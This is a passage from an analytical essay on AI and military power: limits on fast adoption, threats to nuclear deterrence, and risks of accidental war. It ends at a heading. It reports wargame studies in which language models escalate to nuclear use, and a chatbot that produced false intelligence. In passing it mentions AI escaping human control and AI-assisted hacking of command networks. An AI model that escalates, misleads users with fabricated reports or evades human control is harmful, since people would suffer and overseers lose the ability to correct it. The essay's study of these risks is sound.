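### Could AI clear its own path?

One reply to the sceptics is that AI could remove many of the barriers they describe. It could write the software that connects old radios to new drones, test a design in thousands of simulated battles, and rewrite a training course each time the software changed. It might also design motors that need no Chinese magnets. Software can spread quickly even in a slow institution, as the Pentagon's chatbot did.

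Sudden dominance would be harder to achieve where it depends on physical work. *My AI Opinions* considers an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in a year if it had independent control of labs and factories. Sceptics could accept that such an AI is possible but doubt that anyone would soon give it enough labs and factories. Its speed would also depend heavily on how accurate its simulations were. An AI that could predict how a new engine would behave could skip many tests, but if it was wrong, it would have to build another engine and start again.

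Competition might also force armed forces to adopt AI quickly. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared war to stock trading, where trades now happen in milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene. But a slow trader loses money every day, while an army can go decades without fighting an equal and may not notice that it has fallen behind. The pressure is much stronger once a war starts. Ukraine's commanders initially resisted small attack drones, and its officials used to take one to two years to test and approve unmanned systems, which they can now do in as little as two weeks.

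The United States has also moved quickly under pressure, though often late. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that the delays caused hundreds of deaths. But after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of the vehicles in about a year and a half.

Supporters of the sudden-dominance view can also point out that many forecasts of AI progress, including the AI Futures Project's from August, have been too slow. Steckler acknowledges that some people correctly foresaw how AI would first escape human control. But predictions about military hardware have often been too optimistic. Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, and in January the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated".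 People who were right about software may therefore be too optimistic about how soon it will transform armies and factories.

### When obstacles fall together

Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming all of them makes a takeover improbable. The reasoning is sound only if it allows for causes that could remove several obstacles at once.

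Suppose five obstacles each have a 20 percent chance of being overcome within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all five will be overcome is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a great-power war, and that each obstacle independently has an 80 percent chance of being overcome if the war happens but only a 5 percent chance if it does not. Each obstacle still has a 20 percent chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the chance that all five will be overcome is now about 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or 1 in 15, which is roughly 200 times as high.

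These numbers are invented, but the Carnegie study suggests that the problem is real. In Steckler's account, a total war would weaken the political, bureaucratic and cultural obstacles together and shorten testing. An AI that was very good at engineering could also weaken several obstacles together, since it might help with technical problems, testing and integration. A calculation that multiplies probabilities should therefore use the chance that each obstacle falls *given that the others have fallen*.

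The correction does not make a takeover likely. A war would not quickly produce new mines or chip factories, and Steckler expects industrial shortages and the difficulty of integration to outlast the political resistance. Some events would also strengthen several barriers at once. If an autonomous drone killed American soldiers, Congress might cut the drone's funding, testers would demand more evidence and commanders would leave it in storage.

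The total delay depends on whether the steps can overlap. If training soldiers takes two years, building factories takes three and securing minerals takes four, the whole process takes nine years when each step has to wait for the one before. If all three start at once, it takes four. A government at war can do more of this work in parallel, but it still has to wait for the slowest step, and the enemy can use that time to adapt.

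### Evidence that would favour one side

The most useful evidence would come from factories. The arguments of Steckler and Kaveh would be much weaker if AI took a new weapon from design to mass production in months, without years of physical testing or a shortage of parts, or if robots built and repaired most of the other robots in a factory. The sceptics will look right if AI keeps producing excellent designs that wait years for motors and magnets.

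Whether ordinary units change how they fight matters more than how many people in the armed forces have access to a chatbot. It would count against the sceptics if infantry brigades, rather than special offices, were soon using AI agents to plan, supply and fight, and could no longer operate without them. It would support Steckler if the Pentagon bought its 340,000 small drones and many ended up in warehouses because soldiers had not been trained to use them.

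Military exercises could test Weisiger's claim. One side would use AI to plan and command while the other relied on experienced officers, with equal forces and an unfamiliar scenario. Weisiger would expect the AI side to have a modest advantage that shrank as the officers learned. If the AI side instead won nearly every time with few losses, even after the officers had studied its methods, his argument about the limits of genius would be much weaker. Observers can run a similar test on real combat in Ukraine by measuring how many months a new drone or guidance system keeps its advantage before the other side counters it.

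In April 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that the most advanced hacking abilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months, or between April and October 2027. If they are, secrecy will have preserved the leaders' advantage for little more than a year. Scharre's expectation that rivals will soon catch up will be much harder to defend if, in 2028, the best open models are still well behind and the leading companies' private models have pulled further ahead.

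## Could AI make nuclear retaliation fail?

The sceptics' arguments so far mostly concern conventional forces, which a stronger enemy can eventually beat. But a state with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence too. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that states may take great risks to preserve deterrence if it looks likely to fail.

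The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger side usually won, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the weaker side can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet can force it to do very little. If AI made the US and South Korean economies ten times as large, the ratio would be 10,000, and North Korea could still threaten Seoul.

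The threat of nuclear retaliation does little to protect states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor island is hard to believe. But an attacker that wanted to control Russia or China would have to make retaliation fail. It could try to find their hidden weapons, intercept their warheads, disrupt their command networks, or invent a weapon that makes their precautions useless.

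### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Stefanick notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that nuclear submarines have become so hard to detect that they occasionally collide underwater.

AI can pick faint patterns out of noise and combine sonar with data from satellites, magnetic sensors and underwater drones. But a more sensitive system tends to raise more false alarms. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Dividing 30 million square kilometres into squares of 10 kilometres by 10 gives 300,000 squares. If a system raised a false alarm in only one square in a thousand, each sweep would report 300 submarines that did not exist, along with a handful of real ones. Better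 software would reduce the number of false alarms, but decoys that play recordings of submarines would increase it again.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make huge satellite fleets affordable by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites would look for submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones would follow any that the satellites found. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the same technologies and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, can improve detection, and only gradually. According to a longer summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the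 foreseeable future. If Sanchez is right, making satellites cheaper won't help much, because a larger fleet still couldn't detect submarines.

Other forecasts also conflict. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, looked ahead to the 2050s and found that the advantages of these submarines are "likely to evaporate", according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020). David Stupples, cited in Asia Times, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Some of this disagreement is only about dates, since submarines could be safe in 2045 and exposed in 2055. An intelligence explosion might make them detectable sooner, but it would not make radar work through seawater, and someone would still have to build the new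 sensors and test them at sea.

A network for detecting submarines is much easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. In *China's Burgeoning Undersea Sensor Net Aims to Turn the Ocean Transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese network in the western Pacific with five layers, from the seabed to space. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in nearby waters, known as bastions, which they can guard with ships, aircraft and mines. Stefanick therefore expects new sensors to protect these submarines more than they threaten them. The United States also had fewer attack submarines to send into the bastions in 2022 than in 1985, 50 compared with 96.

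### The odds against five submarines

Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim a system of this kind could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent, though analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London add significant caveats. Even if the claim is true, an attacker would still be taking a large risk.

Suppose five submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of destroying all five, which leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one survives. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. To cut the chance of a survivor to 1 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each submarine, which means failing against one in 500 rather than one in 20.

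| Submarines at sea | Chance that at least one survives, at 0.95 per boat | Probability per boat needed to cut that chance to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 0.99 |
| 5 | 23 percent | 0.998 |
| 10 | 40 percent | 0.999 |

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has only about one submarine on patrol, so it has more to fear from better sensors than the United States does.

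These figures assume that each boat's survival is independent of the others', which may be wrong. Suppose a new sensor has a 95 percent chance of revealing every submarine and otherwise reveals none. Each boat still has a 5 percent chance of survival, but they would all survive or all be lost, so the chance that any survives falls from 23 percent to 5 percent. A failure of command could be just as bad for the defender, because five intact submarines cannot retaliate if their crews never receive an order and have no instructions for that case.

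Shared errors can also ruin the attacker's plan. Say its analysts report a 0.998 probability of destroying each submarine, but there is a 10 percent chance that decoys have fooled them and the true figure is 0.5. The chance that at least one submarine survives is then about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. No navy can rehearse the simultaneous destruction of another country's submarines, so the attacker's leaders could never be sure that their analysts were right.

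How much risk leaders would accept is a political question. Most academic specialists think that even a few surviving weapons would deter an attack. But American policy has also long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An AI system that could destroy 90 percent of an enemy's weapons might therefore embolden a president without making the country safe.

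The Cold War is a partial test. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says the US could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy says the US could never have carried out a disarming strike. Either way, this lead did not let the US dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

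### Finding missiles on roads

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath nets. Finding these trucks suits AI better. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign programmers plenty of pictures for training their models.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses the claim that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be 24 kilometres away by the next pass, anywhere within a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres. If a satellite passed every two minutes, the circle would shrink to 13 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs many more satellites as well as better software. It also has to allow for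 its missiles' flight time, which is up to half an hour between continents.

The defender can often respond cheaply by putting nets over more roads, building dummy launchers, or moving the real ones at night and under cloud. AI can help design the deception, and a 2019 War on the Rocks article suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app". *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) also advises the American military to use AI for deception.

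The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is unsure, with good reason, because programs often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. But an answer that misses one launcher in 20 would not be good enough for a disarming strike.

A surprise attack in peacetime is a more serious danger. Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons until tension rises, and Pimpale points out that an attacker who struck without warning would only have to search for the few submarines at sea. The defender can reduce this danger by always keeping some launchers on the move, which costs more and makes accidents more likely but doesn't require any AI.

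### Intercepting warheads

An attacker that missed a few weapons could try to shoot down their warheads. These travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among light decoys that look the same to radar. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 percent, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and a single surviving submarine might launch many more.

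AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors, but Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make interceptors much cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can win by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while missiles cost the same as before, the defence could win. Pimpale imagines a superpower putting about 100,000 interceptors into orbit at a price it could afford.

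The evidence for such a large saving is weak. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by roughly half to 70 percent, making rockets two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this, for example that the price of some components mostly reflects testing, but welding, fuel and launches will still cost money. A rival only months behind in AI could also make its missiles cheaper.

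The rival can also add decoys, fire missiles that manoeuvre, or attack the defence system itself. Or it can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, which even a perfect missile defence would not stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean by itself, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's country.

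### Disrupting command networks

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their use. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so better targeting wouldn't destroy them.

Hacking is harder to judge. AI can find software flaws quickly, as Anthropic's Mythos has shown, and nuclear networks almost certainly contain some. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a rival's warning system but thinks the attacker might confuse or delay it. Fearon expects the effects of hacking to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons before engineers restored the network. An attacker also cannot test malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and a government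 that discovered the code might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

Defenders can isolate their most important computers, maintain several independent networks and distribute codes on paper. They can also prepare for the loss of all communication. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

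Present-day AI is more useful for hacking than for any other route to preventing retaliation, and hacking is also the route whose defences outsiders know least about. Because one flaw could affect a whole fleet, the assumption that failures are independent may not hold. But disabling the communications network would not prevent retaliation as long as crews carry instructions they can follow without a signal.

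### New weapons and slow shipyards

An AI might also discover a way to attack that nobody has considered. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, take this possibility seriously in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argue that defence planning relies on military programmes and science advancing at the same pace.

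Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. If AI made research on detecting submarines five times as fast, the 11 years of construction would bring 55 years of progress at the old rate, and the navy would receive a submarine designed to evade outdated detection methods.

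Generous and colleagues cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of complex proteins, as an example of such a jump. At the pace of progress before 2016, programs would not have predicted these shapes as well until the 2070s. They also write that a small team of mathematicians might spend $1 million on one promising approach to breaking a code, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand approaches for a few hundred dollars. A state can therefore afford to try many ideas that will probably fail.

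This works best when answers can be checked quickly. Generous and colleagues include new methods of identifying undersea vehicles among such problems, which is only partly convincing. A program can test a method against old recordings in minutes, but only sea trials can show whether it works against a quieter boat or a new decoy. An attacker would also need time to launch satellites, build interceptors and train crews. Pimpale estimates that a disarming capability would take two to five years to build, even with a sufficient lead in AI.

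The mismatch is most dangerous if the attacker needs only new software while the defender needs a new submarine. If the attack depends on thousands of satellites, the defender can watch them go up and start adding decoys and launchers long before the last one is in orbit. Generous and colleagues don't think modifying existing systems will necessarily be enough. They favour preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, and they admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. As of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned that a state that made one would keep it secret.

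### When fear is enough

A 2018 RAND report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". This is compatible with Fearon's conclusion, because a state can fear an attack that would be too risky for its enemy to attempt.

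A country with 300 warheads might expect a first strike to destroy 90 percent of them and missile defences to stop 90 percent of the rest, so that only three would reach their targets. If its leaders think deterrence requires ten to get through, they need 1,000 warheads. If they then hear that better AI will let only 5 percent of their warheads survive a first strike, they need 2,000. The rival may build more missiles in response because it can see the buildup but not the fear that caused it.

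Launch on warning is much cheaper. The country would fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before any warhead landed, so it could launch all 300 of its weapons. Of these, 30 would get through the same defences, and the country would not have to build any new missiles. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. Faster weapons would leave someone in that position less time to think.

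Such fears can change what states do. Fearon thinks that worry about American missile defence, along with the US withdrawal from the 1972 treaty, helped persuade Russia to develop the Poseidon torpedo. Yet the few dozen American interceptors could not stop a large Russian attack. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also expect frightened states to let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or to communicate less with their submarines. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accident more likely.

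### What would settle the question

Only a nuclear war could prove that a disarming strike would work, but several kinds of evidence would narrow the disagreement. For submarines, the best evidence would be long trials in which a navy tried to follow its own boats in the open ocean while their crews used decoys and did everything else they could to escape. The important results would be how many boats the navy tracked at once, for how long, and with how many false alarms. One brief detection in calm water would prove little. Navies keep such results secret, so outsiders will probably have to rely on less direct signs.

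Pimpale's forecast is easier to check. If the price of interceptors and radar satellites has not fallen sharply by the early 2030s, his route to a disarming strike will look much less likely. Rivals can also see large fleets of satellites, which gives them time to respond.

Winter-Levy notes that better software could suddenly make a state much better at analysing data it already collects, without its rivals noticing. In 1949, filters on American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Comparable evidence probably won't reveal the first superintelligence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

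The behaviour of navies may be the best public clue to whether submarines can still hide. The US Navy has made the Columbia-class submarine its highest priority since 2013, and the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. US admirals know far more than outside analysts about what modern sonar can find. If they began moving warheads to other hiding places, or kept their submarines in guarded waters near home as Russia and China do, that would suggest they no longer believed submarines could stay hidden in the open ocean.

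## Do AI advice and machine speed make unintended war more likely?

A nuclear state that prepares to fire as soon as it is warned of an attack has less time to notice a mistake, and AI could cause more mistakes. People may believe false information produced by software. Automated systems may react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. An AI adviser may also favour escalation, a step up to more threatening or violent action. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. American forces have reportedly come close to acting on a chatbot's error, but nobody has yet seen two automated forces start a war by accident, and the evidence that AI advisers favour escalation comes from games.

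### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the error on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

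Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence.

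Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, which is hard to believe because the analyst had used the chatbot.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Other outlets repeated CNN's account, so they do not confirm it independently. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board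 China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions.

Within days, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. Feng's article, in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts but no officials. One analyst, Shen Yi of Fudan University, wants the two countries to agree on ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, which he thinks they could do without sharing military models or sensitive data. The story broke six days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, which may have given both governments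 a reason to say little.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is probably an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but China would still have had to decide to fight over it.

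The Yinhe incident also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI. AI lets an analyst write more reports and makes them look more polished. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a month and 1 percent contain a serious error, so one bad report goes out. If AI lets the office write 1,000 reports and halves the error rate, five bad reports go out, and the people who check them have ten times as much to read.

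### Why people accept a wrong answer

Psychologists have studied automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, since the 1990s. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Everyone had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

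Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how a robot's advice affects decisions to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

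In the largest of these experiments, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A military that gives everyone a chatbot and a short course could therefore produce many users who know just enough about AI to be the most likely to trust it too much.

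These participants were mostly students or members of the public, and their mistakes harmed no one. But something similar happened in combat in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified both aircraft as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question it. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

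The Chinese ship case differs from all these because many officers who read the report about the ship may have thought a human analyst had reached its conclusion, whereas a Patriot operator knows that the label on the screen comes from a computer. Training the officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless they also knew where the claim came from.

### When machines react to each other

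In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a textbook about flies on Amazon above $23 million. Every day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other then set its price at 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because its seller did not have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy for any customer who ordered it. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, so they doubled roughly every three days. The prices rose because of how two working programs interacted, which neither seller had tested.

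Armed forces could have the same problem at much higher speed. Two navies might send armed drone boats to patrol the same strait, with one navy's boats programmed to aim at anything that comes within a kilometre and the other's to fire at anything that aims at them. Either rule might work well in exercises, but together they would start a battle as soon as two opposing boats came within a kilometre of each other. The navies could not test the combination beforehand because each would keep its rule secret. Paul Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped push American share prices down by hundreds of points within minutes.

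The flash crash ended soon after a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered most of their losses. No equivalent body can stop two hostile navies, so each would have to build a pause into its own systems and accept that the enemy might use it to shoot first. Supporters of fast automation emphasise this risk.

RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong looked for this kind of escalation in a wargame about a crisis in East Asia. Their report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Because this was one game in which human players imagined what the machines would do, it shows how such a war might start but is weak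 evidence of how likely one is.

Some evidence also suggests that replacing crews with machines can make war less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an uncrewed drone. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, American military officers and other security professionals also responded less violently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. A fight between drone boats might therefore end in a diplomatic protest rather than retaliation.

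Speed is most dangerous when automated systems can hit a target whose loss a government could not ignore, such as a warship with 300 sailors or a radar that warns of nuclear attack. If drones are allowed to fire automatically only at other drones, leaders usually still have time to decide whether to go to war over the fight.

### Language models as national leaders

A language model that gives accurate information could still recommend the wrong response. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs led to the use of nuclear weapons. The model most inclined to use them was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training given to the public versions. The experiment was crude, with only 14 turns in each simulation, and the models were far behind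 current ones.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in longer crises between two fictional nuclear superpowers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell.

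In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side escalated to threatening strategic strikes, which could destroy the other country. The table gives the rates for each model. Each model played 14 sides in total, counting both sides when it played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
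|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

The models wrote about nuclear weapons mostly as tools. Claude wrote that limited nuclear use would show "that conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". Gemini threatened to launch at the enemy's population centres and wrote, "we either win together or perish together." GPT-5.2 described one set of strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an all-out nuclear war.

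Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear step, its opponent reduced the violence only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly. The most peaceful action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of all actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. Its earlier restraint left its opponents unprepared when it struck near the end. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a company that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would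 have got a badly misleading impression of how it behaves.

### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne's simulation is weaker evidence about how models would advise real leaders than its nuclear statistics suggest. The models had to play leaders, some of them described in the instructions as unpredictable or willing to take risks. One scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The models could win by gaining territory, and destroying a city had no consequences for them outside the game. A model that plays an aggressive leader would not necessarily recommend aggression, and it might give very different answers if a general asked it to list the risks of a strike.

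Comparisons with people help show whether behavior in a war game comes from the model or from the game's design. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. The humans and the models agreed on much of the overall response, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Payne did not run a human control group, so it is unclear how often experts under the same rules would have used nuclear weapons. No government has used them in war since 1945, but this is a weak comparison because real leaders have not faced 21 crises designed to bring them close to nuclear war.

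Models have shown restraint in some tests. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended escalation noticeably less often than Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one game of Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

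These results are a poor basis for ranking companies. An earlier Claude looked cautious in the CSIS test and a later one had the highest nuclear use in Payne's table, but both the models and the questions differed. Across the studies, the wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. The same applies to real advice, because staff officers write the questions. An officer who tells a model that the president must answer an ultimatum by six in the morning may get more aggressive options than one who leaves out the deadline, without realising that the deadline made the difference.

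Wording can also help limit escalation. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) repeated a recent wargame experiment with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. That seems reasonable for planning and analysis, but one officer can remove a setting that another has added. A better test of real advice would be to give experienced officers the same crisis, let a random half consult a model, and compare what the two groups recommend to a president.

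### Who may order a nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such commitment China had made with the United States. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy to a defence law that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

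Russia did not join either pledge. It inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker would still have to send the final order. Many states without nuclear weapons want stronger guarantees, and in late 2025 more than 100 of them supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it.

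The wording of the Lima statement leaves a large gap. Suppose an AI system wrongly flags a rival as fuelling its missiles, another AI turns this into a polished warning, and a president reads it and personally orders a strike. A human has made the decision, so nobody has broken the pledge. The 2022 promise covers this danger better because it mentions the information behind a decision as well as the order. But governments could interpret its word "critical" narrowly, and no pledge provides for inspections.

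Leaders may also see an advantage in giving up control. A president's threat to start a nuclear war over a small ally is hard to believe, but if a machine will launch automatically once enemy troops cross a border, the enemy cannot hope that the president will lose their nerve. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve.

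*Out of the Loop Again* tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. Threats that relied on automated launch seemed more credible than other nuclear threats and could make people more willing to back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who wrote the paper, still call such systems extremely dangerous.

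Survey respondents have to accept that the system works as described, but a real enemy might suspect that the president had kept a secret off switch, and its existence would be as hard to disprove as any other claim about software. The machine would also have to stay connected long after the crisis that justified it. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be 26 percent. It is hard to think of a dispute where the added credibility would be worth that risk.

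### What a person can catch

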